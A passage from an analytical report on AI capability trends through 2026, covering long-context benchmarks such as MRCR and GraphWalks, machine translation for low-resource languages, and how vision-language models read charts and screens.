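Prompt layout also matters for long documents. *Long context prompting tips* (Willison, 2024) summarizes Anthropic's advice to put the documents first and the question last, which improved answers by up to 30% in Anthropic's tests.

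Google released Gemini 1.5 Pro with a million-token window in February 2024 and reported near-perfect recall on needle-in-a-haystack tests. By then simple retrieval was more or less solved, at least for models with the longest windows.

### Tests that need more than a search

A needle usually stands out from the text around it and shares words with the question, so a model can find it without understanding much of the document. Researchers soon built harder tests.

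RULER, which NVIDIA researchers published in 2024, hides several needles among similar-looking ones. It also tests whether models can follow a chain of variables that refer to one another and pick out the most frequent words in a long list. Nearly all the models did very well on the plain needle test, but their RULER scores fell substantially as the input grew.

NoLiMa, from Adobe Research (2025), removes the words that the question and the needle share. The text might state that a character lives next to a certain opera house, and the question might be which character has been to the city where it stands. The model can recognise the needle only by connecting the opera house to its city. GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3% on short inputs to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, a quarter of its context window.

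*Same Task, More Tokens* (Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg, 2024) isolated the effect of input length on reasoning by keeping each question and the facts needed to answer it the same while adding more and more irrelevant text around them. Accuracy dropped at lengths of a few thousand tokens, far below the models' context limits.

Results like these led researchers to distinguish the advertised window from the effective context length, the longest input on which a model still works acceptably. One way to define it is

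effective length = largest L at which S(L′) ≥ t × S(short) for every L′ up to L

where S is the score at a given input length and t is a chosen threshold. With t at 85%, GPT-4o would need at least 84.4% on NoLiMa to pass. At 32,000 tokens it falls well short, so its effective length on this test is below 32,000 although its window holds 128,000. RULER sets a fixed pass mark instead, based on an older model's score on short inputs. Either way, the result belongs to a model and a task together, since the same model can have a long effective length for searching and a short one for reasoning.

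### Telling eight similar poems apart

The best-documented series of scores since 2025 comes from MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution), a test of which OpenAI published its own version. The model reads a long artificial conversation in which a user keeps asking for similar things, such as poems about the same subject. It then has to reproduce one of them, say the fourth poem. The hardest version has eight near-identical requests. The score is the average similarity between the model's text and the correct text, so a partly correct answer earns some credit.

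The table gives scores on this eight-needle version in rough order of release, from September 2025 to September 2026. The second column covers inputs of about 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, and the third 512,000 to a million.

| Model | Up to 256K | Up to 1M |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.8% | 18.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.4% | 24.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.5% | 32.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% | 78.3% |
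| GPT-5.4 | 79.3% | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 96.3% |

The first four rows come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which takes its Gemini scores from an outside tester, Context Arena. OpenAI reported the last two rows. The shorter-input scores for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 come from thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 2*. The longer-input score for GPT-5.4 comes from AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context*, and the one for Claude Opus 4.7 comes from allthings.how. Developers and testers use different settings, so small differences in the table mean little. For example, Context Arena measured GPT-5.2 at 63.9% on the shorter inputs, while OpenAI reported 70.0%.

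Anthropic advertised a rise from 18.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 76% for Opus 4.6. Both numbers are in the system card, but the 76% comes from Opus 4.6's maximum effort setting. With the same reasoning allowance as Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.6 scored 78.3%. That closed 73% of the gap between Sonnet 4.5's score and a perfect score in about four months.

Opus is also Anthropic's larger and more expensive line of models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the direct successor to Sonnet 4.5, scored 65.1% according to AI Insight Log, which closes 57% of the gap. Most of the jump therefore remains when both models come from the same line.

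The starting score is harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse on the shorter inputs than on the longer ones, so something other than length must have held it back. Perhaps it confused the eight similar requests or failed to answer in the required form. Gemini 3 Flash's 32.6% is probably a better guide to what models could do at the end of 2025. Measured from that score, Opus 4.6 still closed about two thirds of the gap.

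Claude Opus 4.7 then fell back to 32.2%. As Thezvi understands it, Opus 4.6 had relied on a very large reasoning budget that its successor did not support. If so, part of the earlier jump came from the extra computing the model could use on each question rather than a lasting improvement in how it reads.

Anthropic's priorities may also have contributed to Opus 4.7's lower score on MRCR. The test fills the input with near-duplicates to confuse the model, which ordinary users rarely do, and Anthropic came to prefer other tests. A developer has an obvious motive to play down a test on which its new model does worse. But Opus 4.7 improved on GraphWalks, a test of reasoning over long inputs, so not all of its long-context abilities declined.

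On MRCR, OpenAI's models went from 36.6% with GPT-5.4 in March 2026 to 96.3% with GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI doesn't explain how. Astra scored 100% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, so the test is close to saturation. AnotherWrapper's *Long Context* (2026), a commercial ranking page, lists the highest score up to December 2026, 98.5% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. It doesn't give the input length, which strongly affects scores. GPT-5 had already scored 95.2% in 2025 on a version with only two needles and 128,000 tokens, according to LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR*.

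### Following links through a million tokens

GraphWalks, also from OpenAI, fills the context window with a list of which points in a network link to which, using meaningless labels for the points. In one type of task, the model has to name every point that links directly to a given one (its "parents"). In the other, a breadth-first search (BFS), it has to find every point exactly a certain number of steps away. BFS is harder because each step depends on the one before, so a model that misses a point early also misses everything reachable only through it.

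Scores combine precision, the share of the model's answers that are right, with recall, the share of the right answers that it found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If ten points are correct and the model names eight of them along with four wrong ones, its precision is 67%, its recall 80% and its F1 score 73%.

The label "1M" on GraphWalks results is misleading because, according to Anthropic's system card, the set contains 100 problems of 256,000 tokens as well as 100 of just over a million. The card reports scores for the whole set and for the shorter half, so the score on the longer half is twice the overall score minus the score on the shorter half.

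| Task and model | 256K problems | All problems | 1M problems (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFS, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.9% | 25.6% | 6.3% |
| BFS, Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.5% | 41.2% | 20.9% |
| Parents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.0% | 50.2% | 19.4% |
| Parents, Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.1% | 71.1% | 47.1% |

When Anthropic announced "a qualitative shift" in how much context its model could use, Opus 4.6 scored only about 21% on searches through a million tokens. Even on the parents task, which is little more than looking up one label many times, its score fell from nearly perfect at 256,000 tokens to below 50% at a million.

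The effective context length of Opus 4.6 depends on which of these results is used. If the model must keep at least 85% of its score at 256,000 tokens, it just passes at a million tokens on MRCR, scoring 78.3 compared with 91.9. At maximum effort it narrowly fails, scoring 76.0 compared with 93.0. It fails by a wide margin on both GraphWalks tasks. Using scores on short inputs as the baseline would make the test stricter.

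Later models did better. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 58.6% on the BFS task, according to thezvi, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 80.0% in April 2026, according to *System Card*, be7a's Hacker News summary of Anthropic's results. If the mix of problems stayed the same, Mythos must have scored at least 60% on the longest ones, even if it scored 100% on the rest. *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026) reports that Anthropic's next general model nearly doubled its predecessor's score on multi-step reasoning over a million tokens, but gives no figures.

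Comparisons between companies are less reliable. Be7a lists GPT-5.4 at 21.4% on the BFS task, and CodingFleet, which compiles figures from other sites, lists GPT-5.5 at 45.4%. Anthropic changed the test for its own models in two ways that tend to raise scores, and the OpenAI figures may not include these changes. The task asks models to list certain points, and in many problems the right answer is that none exist. The original scoring gave no credit for that answer, but Anthropic gave full credit. Anthropic also reworded the instructions because some models had misunderstood which points to list.

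Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* reports a BFS score of 68.4% "at 1M tokens" for Sonnet 4.6. That would be far above Opus 4.6's 41.2%, so the score may cover only the shorter problems.

### What remains of the gap

Within months of Kamradt's test, finding one planted sentence was no longer a serious obstacle. Learning to tell near-duplicates apart at a million tokens took about nine months, counting from Gemini 3 Flash to GPT-6 Astra. That starting point makes progress look faster than it was, because developers had been working on long inputs since at least 2023. Reasoning over many scattered facts has also improved quickly since February 2026, but the best reliable score is still well below the ceiling, and OpenAI's launch page for Astra gives no GraphWalks result.

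It isn't clear how well these scores predict performance on ordinary work. A short program could solve any GraphWalks problem almost instantly, so an agent that can run code doesn't need to solve it by reading. But no such program can work out how one clause in a pile of contracts subtly changes the meaning of another. And the agents in OSWorld 2.0 that forgot a user's conditions failed to notice unprompted that an earlier detail had become relevant, a skill MRCR doesn't test.

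Anthropic has moved towards more realistic tests. The long-context section of the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports only one test, ProgramBench, in which an agent receives a finished program and its documentation and has to write code that behaves the same way. The agent works in five rounds, each with a fresh context window of up to a million tokens. Opus 5 passed 83% of the hidden tests after one round and 93% after five, compared with 80% and 90% for Claude Opus 4.8.

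Anthropic calls this a strong measure of long-context coding, but the score combines reading ability with programming skill. Each round also starts from the code already written, so an agent can do well without keeping everything in its context window. A model whose memory failed at half a million tokens might score nearly as well as one without that problem.

Developers have meanwhile found ways for models to need less context. One is compaction, in which the model summarises its history and continues from the summary. For BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Anthropic had Opus 4.6 do this every 50,000 tokens, a twentieth of its window, and let it use up to 10 million tokens in total. Raising the total from one million to 10 million helped noticeably on very hard questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing from a higher limit, so the ability to work from their own summaries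 seems to be new to recent models.

Summaries lose details, such as why an attempted repair failed. OpenAI therefore added an experimental feature to its programming tool Codex that lets Astra keep notes and search its earlier context windows. This turns part of the long-context problem back into retrieval, which models already do well. The model still has to recognise when a search would be useful.

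## Translation and language skill in low-resource languages

Developers can produce as many practice tasks for computer use, tool calling and long context as they are willing to pay for. A program can generate a network of links or a fault on a simulated phone, but it can't write good Dinka unless it is already proficient in the language. Developers who turn to a neglected language first have to find text that speakers have written, or pay speakers to write it.

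### What makes a language low-resource

A low-resource language has little usable text or recorded speech, even if many people speak it. According to Google, about 37 million people in Ethiopia and Kenya use Oromo, but Google Translate did not include the language until 2022.

The scarcest material for translation is parallel text, meaning sentences paired with their translations. *Scaling neural machine translation to 200 languages* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2024) calls a language high-resource if it has at least a million such pairs with another language. That threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) found a clear change in translation quality at around a million pairs when it compared 1,560 languages. Quality also changed clearly at about 40,000 pairs, which is roughly the Bible plus one other source.

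Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues (2022), in *No Language Left Behind*, blame the lag in low-resource translation on past investment, research norms, organisations' priorities and a Western outlook, as well as a lack of data. Meta AI counted fewer than 25 African languages in widely used translation tools in 2022.

### Why the web is a poor source

Developers build a model's vocabulary of tokens from sample text, so a rare script may get hardly any tokens of its own. Robinson, Ogayo and colleagues (2023) found in *ChatGPT MT* that ChatGPT needed several tokens for each character of Ol Chiki, a script used for Santali. A sentence in such a script becomes a long string of fragments, which takes more computation to process and is probably harder to learn from. Developers can fix this by giving small languages extra weight in the sample, as Meta did in 2022.

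Finding the text is harder. A developer needs software that recognises the language, and for a rare language even a tiny error rate can fill the collection with pages in other languages. As a hypothetical example, suppose one web page in 100,000 is in the right language and the software wrongly accepts 0.1% of the others. From a million pages, it would collect the ten right ones and about 1,000 wrong ones.

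In *Unlocking Zero-Resource Machine Translation to Support New Languages in Google Translate*, Caswell and Bapna (2022) report that their first collection of text, made with a standard language identifier, was too noisy to use. They trained a better identifier on more than 1,000 languages, removed sentences that were in a larger related language, and had native speakers help with the filters. When people checked samples from 68 languages, more than 70% of the text was good and in the right language.

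Even genuine text can be poor training data. The Bible exists in over 2,000 languages, and its numbered verses make the translations easy to align. But Alastruey and colleagues point out that the language is often old and formal, so a system that learned to write from it would sound very unnatural.

### Finding and making parallel text

Developers can mine the web for sentences that happen to be translations of each other. A small model called a sentence encoder turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and sentences with the same meaning get similar lists in any language. For NLLB-200, Meta's 2022 translation system, Costa-jussà and colleagues trained encoders covering 148 languages to imitate an existing one, so that their lists were comparable. Software then scored possible pairs:

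score(x, y) = cos(x, y) / (average similarity of x and y to their nearest neighbours)

Here cos measures how similar two lists are, and the average covers the four nearest neighbours of each sentence. The researchers set a minimum score of 1.06. A pair with a similarity of 0.80 passes if the average similarity to the neighbours is 0.70 (a score of 1.14) and fails if it is 0.78 (1.03). This filters out generic sentences that resemble many others. Mining produced more than 1.1 billion new sentence pairs.

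Back-translation creates translation pairs from text in a single language. A person's Oromo sentence is first translated into English by an existing model, perhaps badly. The developer then trains the model to translate that English back into the original Oromo. Any mistakes are in the English input, so the model still learns to write real Oromo.

Caswell and Bapna built a translation model without parallel text for most of its languages. They trained it on translations for 112 languages and on text without translations for 1,138. For the untranslated text, software deleted parts of a sentence and the model restored them. Both tasks used the same label for the output language, so the model learned to respond to the French label by writing fluent French with the meaning of the input, whether the input was English or damaged French. It could then translate into languages for which it had seen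 no translations.

Models also translate a language better when they are trained on related ones. Alastruey and colleagues found that some languages with fewer than 1,000 pairs translated well, probably because they closely resemble a larger language. Unrelated languages tend to interfere with each other, so NLLB-200 contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to at most two of them. Languages from the same family ended up using similar experts.

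Commissioning translations is the most direct method, but good translators are hard to find. Alastruey and colleagues describe communities where older people are native speakers of the local language and usually speak an official language well, while younger people are fluent in the official language and often in English but less proficient in the local one. A translator into K'iche', a language of Guatemala, may therefore work better from Spanish than from English. Isolated English sentences are also hard to translate because "you" doesn't show whether the speaker is addressing one person or several, or how formally. Meta gave its translators whole paragraphs, with notes on who was speaking and in what tone.

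### NLLB-200 and the 44% gain

BLEU, the usual measure of translation quality, compares a machine's translation with a human one. It uses the share of the machine's single words that also occur in the human version (p₁), and the same share for runs of two, three and four words (p₂ to p₄):

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

B lowers the score of translations that are too short. If the shares are 80%, 60%, 45% and 35% and there is no length penalty, the score is 52. A common rule of thumb is that translations scoring below 10 are almost useless and those scoring 30 to 40 are understandable to good. A correct translation can still score badly if it uses different words from the human translation it is compared with.

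Meta's claim that NLLB-200 improved BLEU by 44% comes from a comparison with DeltaLM, the best earlier system, on 101 languages. Both scores use a version of BLEU that splits text into word pieces, so it also works for languages written without spaces.

| Direction | DeltaLM | NLLB-200 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of English | 26.6 | 34.0 | 28% |
| Into English | 33.2 | 41.2 | 24% |
| Between other languages | 16.4 | 23.7 | 45% |
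| All directions | 16.7 | 24.0 | 44% |

Scores rose by seven or eight points in every row. The percentage gain is higher in the third row because its starting score was lower, and that row contains about 98% of the 10,000 translation directions. For translation between English and another language, the gain was closer to a quarter. The 44% figure also excludes roughly half of NLLB-200's languages, because the comparison used an older test that didn't include them.

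The improvement held up reasonably well on measures other than BLEU. People rated translations in 55 directions on a five-point scale that puts meaning before fluency, and 38 of the directions averaged above 4. Four months after launch, NLLB-200 was the third most used translation engine among Wikipedia editors, and articles translated with it had the lowest deletion rate, at 0.13%. Editors correct translations before publishing them, though, so the Wikipedia figures show that the output was useful but not that it was accurate.

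Languages with very little data still scored lower than high-resource languages. Costa-jussà and colleagues measured translation quality with chrF++, a score out of 100 that compares short runs of characters as well as words, which suits languages with long words that change form. In a version of the model with their main training improvements, translation into English scored 56.4 for languages with very little data and 61.4 for high-resource languages. Translation out of English scored 41.2 and 52.9, respectively.

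### Google's 24 and 110 new languages

Google Translate added 24 languages in May 2022, the first it had added without translated examples. Where human translations were available for testing, Google's model had BLEU scores between 10 and 40, or from barely intelligible to good. Caswell and Bapna wrote that quality "still lags far behind" that of the larger languages.

In June 2024 Google added 110 more languages to Google Translate. Caswell (2024), in *110 new languages are coming to Google Translate*, says that they have 614 million speakers and credits PaLM 2, a large language model, with more efficiently learning closely related languages, such as Awadhi, which is close to Hindi. Cantonese had long been one of the most requested languages, but suitable text was hard to find because written Cantonese often overlaps with Mandarin. The additions brought the total to 243 languages, according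 to SiliconANGLE's *Google uses AI to bring 110 new languages to Translate* (2024). Neither article gives quality scores, so the expansion is much better evidence of coverage than of translation skill.

### Language models against dedicated systems

When Robinson and colleagues tested ChatGPT in 2023, the translation model NLLB-200 outperformed it on 169 of 201 languages (84%). ChatGPT beat NLLB-200 on 47% of the high-resource languages but only 6% of the low-resource ones. One of its worst results was for Serbian in Cyrillic script, where it scored 3 in chrF++ and NLLB-200 scored 60. ChatGPT may have answered in the Latin alphabet, which Serbian also uses, so low scores don't necessarily reflect poor knowledge of a language.

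GPT-4 had already closed part of the gap between ChatGPT and NLLB-200. On the 20 languages in which Robinson and colleagues tested both GPT-4 and ChatGPT, ChatGPT trailed NLLB-200 by an average of 11.8 points and GPT-4 by 5.3. The improvement was largest in low-resource languages. In Hausa, GPT-4 scored 40 and ChatGPT 22, while in French the two were almost equal. OpenAI may have added more text in low-resource languages, but general improvement could produce the same pattern, since French scores had little room to rise.

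The most useful comparison from 2026 is *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* by Bansal, Lewis and colleagues. They tested Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and several language models on sentences about health and the pandemic in 36 languages. The table gives chrF++ scores for the better of the two dedicated systems and for GPT-5.4.

| Language | Out of English: dedicated | Out of English: GPT-5.4 | Into English: dedicated | Into English: GPT-5.4 |
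|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.2 | 75.1 | 75.2 | 74.9 |
| Swahili | 61.6 | 60.6 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| Nepali | 56.2 | 49.2 | 74.4 | 72.9 |
| Amharic | 35.8 | 31.5 | 61.0 | 60.7 |
| Lingala | 65.6 | 46.1 | 52.2 | 39.1 |

GPT-5.4 translates from Amharic and Nepali almost as well as the dedicated systems, but it translates into them less well. chrF++ scores depend on the output language, so Amharic's 36 and 61 are not directly comparable. Oddly, Microsoft's system scored 19 points higher than any other system when translating into Lingala, but scored lower when translating into English. It may have been trained on very similar sentences or on the test itself.

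Bansal and colleagues call a translation system usable for a language if it scores at least 30 on BLEU and 45 on chrF++. Among the low-resource languages that aid organisations had prioritised, only Khmer and Lingala had a usable system for translating from English, while about half had one for translating into English. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite produced usable English from 13 priority languages, and Google Translate and Microsoft from 12 each. This count does not clearly support the paper's conclusion that language models are not competitive with dedicated systems for these languages. Flash-Lite is one of Google's cheaper models, and the test did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

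For translation into Hausa, the gap between OpenAI's best tested model and the best dedicated system shrank from 13 points in 2023 to 3.7 in 2026, a half-life of roughly a year and a half. The best OpenAI model tested in 2026 was GPT-5.4-mini, which did slightly better than GPT-5.4. The half-life is very approximate because it covers only one language and the two studies used different sentences, but it is still much longer than OSWorld's, which is about five to six months.

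Differences between developers can be large. *Round-trip* tests translate a text through other languages and back, then compare the result with the original. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash scored 91.0 with high-resource languages and 75.4 with African and South American ones. The next-best model scored 43.7 on the latter. Google's long work on translation data may explain the gap, though the comparison can't show that. *LingBench++* (2025) found that the earlier Gemini 2.5 Flash often returned no text for the lowest-resource languages, such as Nuer.

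*Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) is more favourable, concluding that four frontier models conveyed medical information equally faithfully in high- and low-resource languages. It found lower BLEU scores for the low-resource languages but attributes them to differences in phrasing. The study covered only eight languages and relied on automatic measures that use a model to compare meanings. Bansal and colleagues avoided relying on these measures because many low-resource languages lack adequate support in them.

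### Understanding a language and writing it

Tests of understanding can overstate a model's skill in a low-resource language. In *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), every model did better in English than it did on average across African languages. Yet Gemini 2.0 sorted texts by topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. Translation, especially into African languages, was the hardest of the seven tasks. The models were GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 and others of similar age, so the gap has probably changed.

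Translation scores don't measure reasoning or knowledge either. A model can correctly translate a sentence about an Ethiopian wedding without knowing what usually happens at one. Models have done far worse on questions about everyday culture in Ethiopia than about everyday culture in the United States.

Meta's latest systems also read more languages than they can write. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) introduced speech recognition for more than 1,600 languages, and Omnilingual MT followed in March 2026 with translation for about as many. Omnilingual MT can translate from 1,600 languages with what Alastruey and colleagues call "non-trivial performance", and into about 1,200. They say it understands just over 400 "sufficiently well", compared with about 200 before. Other models could often interpret a rare language but could not write anything resembling the correct text in it.

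These claims depend heavily on the Bible, the only test material that covers so many languages. Meta trained on other books of the Bible and kept the Gospel of John for testing. A good score there does not mean the system can translate a text message or a doctor's instructions. Meta compared its system mostly with open models, such as Llama 3 and Gemma 3, so the results don't show how it would do against the best commercial ones.

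### How reliable the tests are

Many of these results come from FLORES-200, which Meta built for NLLB-200. It contains English sentences from Wikipedia and human translations of them into about 200 languages. Independent raters had to agree with at least 90% of the translations in each language. For the earlier version, FLORES-101, reviewers checked only a fifth of the sentences.

*Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages* (2024) provides corrected translations for four languages, including Xitsonga. *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025) re-examined the translations into Asante Twi, Japanese, Jinghpaw and South Azerbaijani, and notes that the original developers never explained their quality score in detail. A faulty reference translation gives a good machine translation a low score. This affects comparisons between languages most, since some languages' reference sets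 have more faults than others. Faulty references are unlikely to explain NLLB-200's lead over DeltaLM, because both systems were scored against the same ones.

A worse fault of automatic scoring is that many measures can't detect when a system has written in the wrong language. Alastruey and colleagues deal with this by multiplying the score by a language identifier's confidence that the output is in the right language.

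### Whether data or attention sets the pace

Coverage grew quickly once large companies took an interest. In 2020, more than half of the 36 languages in Bansal and colleagues' test had no commercial translation system, but by 2025 all of them had at least one. Much of the necessary text was already on the web, and Meta and Google collected it using better language identifiers and mining. Specialisation also helped. Omnilingual MT's models, which have one to eight billion parameters, match or beat a general model with 70 billion.

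Translation quality has changed much less. Between 2023 and 2026, Google's scores stayed stable for most of the priority languages. Microsoft's scores for translating into English improved, with Khmer rising from 54 to 61, but its scores for translating from English fell for nearly every language in 2025 before partly recovering. Google's score for translating Somali into English dropped by 20 points and then recovered, so some of the changes were unrelated to data.

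Flat scores could mean that the data had run out or that companies moved on after adding a language, and the companies don't publish enough to show which. But across 1,560 languages in a single system, where the developer's general skill is the same, quality rises with the amount of parallel text. Robinson and colleagues found that the number of Wikipedia pages in a language was the best predictor of how ChatGPT compared with NLLB-200. The exceptions also point to usable data rather than attention alone. Closely related languages do well with almost no parallel text of their own, and some languages with over a million pairs do badly because the text is poor or covers very few subjects.

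Developers' attention probably determines when AI starts to improve in a language, and the amount of usable text determines how far it improves, especially at writing. A forecast therefore needs an estimate of how much text already exists that nobody has collected. Where there is little, developers can still increase the supply, but slowly. A FLORES-200 set contains a few thousand sentences and took 119 days on average to translate and check. A million sentence pairs would take several hundred times as much work, and for many languages only a small number of people could do it.

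## Reading documents, charts and screens

A program can draw any number of charts and supply the right answer to every question about them, so developers who turned to chart reading didn't face the shortage of training material that slows work on small languages. Their main obstacle in 2023 was that models received images with most of the fine detail missing.

### How an image becomes input

A vision-language model accepts images as well as text. Software cuts the image into small squares called patches, often 14 pixels wide, and a network called a vision encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers. Another network converts these lists into the form the language model uses for text tokens, and the language model processes them together with the user's question.

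Alibaba's QwenVL, an early vision-language model, worked with images of 448 by 448 pixels, as Li, Meng and colleagues note in *ScreenSpot-Pro* (2025). At 14 pixels per patch, that makes 1,024 patches. Software had to shrink larger images, which erased small details. In Li and colleagues' screenshots of professional software, the average button or menu item covers 0.07% of the image. Shrunk to fit QwenVL's input, it would be about 12 pixels wide, narrower than one patch. Axis labels and footnotes lose detail in the same way.

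With an input of 1,344 by 1,344 pixels, the same button would be about 36 pixels wide, but the model would have to process nine times as many patches and up to 81 times as many comparisons between them. Many developers instead use tiling, in which software cuts the image into tiles, encodes each one in full detail, and adds a shrunken copy of the whole image for orientation. Tiling splits objects that cross the edge of a tile. Li and colleagues write that larger inputs and simple cropping both work poorly at very high resolutions, partly because the models were trained on low-resolution images.

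### What developers changed

Developers raised the resolution that models accept. Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, takes images up to 2,576 pixels across, or 3.75 million pixels in total, according to allthings.how. It scored 98.5% on a visual acuity test from the security company XBOW, compared with 54.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. That is a log-odds gain of 4.0, compared with 0.5 on SWE-bench Verified, so general improvement is an unlikely explanation and sharper images are a more plausible one.

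Developers also generated training data. Software can draw charts from tables of numbers, fill in question templates, and render pages from existing text. For screens, developers paired the text of a button or link with its position in a screenshot. *GUI-Spotlight* (2025) reports that two rival models were each trained on roughly 10 million such examples.

More recently, developers have given models tools to crop and enlarge an image or to analyse it with code. These tools help with a weakness that Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues describe in *Vision language models are blind* (2024). Most models encode the image before considering the question, so the encoder can't concentrate on the part that matters. With a cropping tool, the model can look at that part again after reading the question.

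### Charts from ChartQA to CharXiv

By mid-2024, the standard tests of document and chart reading looked nearly solved. Leading models scored at least 90% on DocVQA, which asks questions about documents, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 90.8% on ChartQA.

The charts in ChartQA came from only four websites and looked alike. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2024) took 174 questions from ChartQA and two similar tests, kept the charts, and wrote new questions about them. The open model SPHINX V2 answered 63.2% of the original questions correctly but only 28.7% of the new ones. Its developers had trained it on practice questions from the same tests, so it had apparently learned the question templates rather than how to read a chart. Commercial models did about as well on the new questions as on the old ones.

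Wang and colleagues then built a harder test, CharXiv, from 2,323 charts picked by hand from scientific papers. Descriptive questions ask for a chart's title, the number of ticks on an axis, or similar details. Reasoning questions require the reader to compare or estimate values, but need no specialist knowledge. GPT-4o correctly answered 84.5% of the descriptive questions and 47.1% of the reasoning questions, while people correctly answered 92.1% and 80.5%.

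In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 81.4% on the reasoning questions, just above the human baseline. The figure comes from Google's launch results, as copied in timkellogg.me's *Bluesky Thread* (2025). It is unclear from the copied results whether the model used tools on this test. The gap to human performance closed in about 17 months. In log-odds, scores rose by about 0.09 a month, roughly half the early pace on OSWorld.

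FigQA is a test that uses figures from biology papers. *Section 6*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 79.7% without tools and 89.0% with them. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, scored 58.5% without tools and 75.1% with them. Human experts scored 77.0%, so the newer model beat them even when it had no tools.

### Screens from ScreenSpot to ScreenSpot-Pro

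Inaccurate clicks spoiled many early attempts at OSWorld. ScreenSpot tests only click accuracy. It gives the model a screenshot and an instruction, then checks whether the point the model chooses lies inside the right element. It has 1,272 instructions for more than 600 screenshots, according to *Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency* (2025). Many of the screenshots show only part of a screen, so the average target fills 2% of the picture. LLM Stats' *ScreenSpot* lists a top score of 95.8%, from an open Alibaba model.

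ScreenSpot-Pro tests whether models can locate targets in screenshots of professional programs such as AutoCAD and Photoshop. Li and colleagues had people with at least five years' experience of these programs capture their full screens while they worked. The 1,581 targets are so small that a random click would hit the right spot about once in 1,400 tries. The best model in January 2025, OS-Atlas-7B, located 18.9% of them, although its developers had built it for this kind of task.

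Li and colleagues raised that score to 48.1% without any training. GPT-4o first guessed where the target was, reasoning for example that a "new" button is probably near "delete". Software cropped the screenshot to that area, OS-Atlas-7B looked for the target there, and GPT-4o checked the result. Many of the earlier errors therefore came from showing the model too much of the screen at once.

| Date | System | Without tools | With tools |
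|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | OS-Atlas-7B | 18.9% | 48.1% |
| October 2025 | GUI-Spotlight | – | 52.8% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 72.7% (setting not stated) | – |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.7% | 83.1% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 79.5% | 92.8% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 92.7% | – |

The Claude scores come from *Section 6*, and Astra's from OpenAI. OpenAI lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 76.9% and Claude Fable 5 at 87.3%, also without tools. Settings affect these scores a lot. For example, allthings.how lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 69.0%, which matches neither figure in the table.

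Without tools, the best ScreenSpot-Pro score rose by 4.0 in log-odds over 20 months, or about 0.2 a month, similar to the early pace on OSWorld. Google's results suggest that this was catch-up and not just general improvement. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, the ScreenSpot-Pro score rose from 11.4% to 72.7%, a log-odds gain of 3.0. On MMMU-Pro, a broad test of questions about images, it rose from 68.0% to 81.0%, a gain of only 0.7. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 nearly matched Gemini 3 Pro on MMMU-Pro, with 80.8%, but scored 3.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro.

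That 3.5% probably understates what GPT-5.1 could do. Google, a competitor of OpenAI, published it, and a model would miss nearly every target if it gave positions in a different format from the one the test requires.

Small research groups made progress too. GUI-Spotlight, a model with seven billion parameters, learned to focus step by step on parts of the screen through reinforcement learning on only 18,500 examples. One version scored 52.8%, but it was built on a ByteDance model that already had extensive training on screens. When applied to a general Alibaba model, the same method raised the score from 26.8% to 38.7%.

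### Circles, crossing lines and clocks

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues tested whether models that scored 90% on charts could see simple shapes. The seven tasks in their BlindTest include counting how often two lines cross, deciding whether two circles overlap, and counting interlocking rings like those in the Olympic logo. Four leading models averaged 58%. Guessing would give 24%, and the researchers assumed that people would score 100%. GPT-4o scored 42% at counting line crossings, compared with 33% for guessing.

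Low resolution doesn't explain these failures. On the crossing-lines test, the models did about equally well at three image sizes, and some reached nearly 100% on easier versions with more space between the shapes. Extra reasoning didn't help.

To find out where the information was lost, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the vision encoder's output in two small open models. The classifier answered the questions about circles and crossing lines with at least 99.47% accuracy, so the encoder had captured the necessary information but the language model had not learned to use it. If the same is true of the large commercial models, whose encoders outsiders can't examine, they need more suitable training rather than sharper images.

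Some of these weaknesses shrank quickly. Claude 3 Sonnet averaged 46% on BlindTest, and its successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 78%. On counting overlapping pentagons, the score rose from 2% to 78%. Guessing would average 20%, so the older model must have made the same kind of mistake consistently. Anthropic released both models before BlindTest came out, so it can't have been aiming at this test.

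*Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (2026) was still using BlindTest in March 2026, which suggests that models had not saturated it by then.

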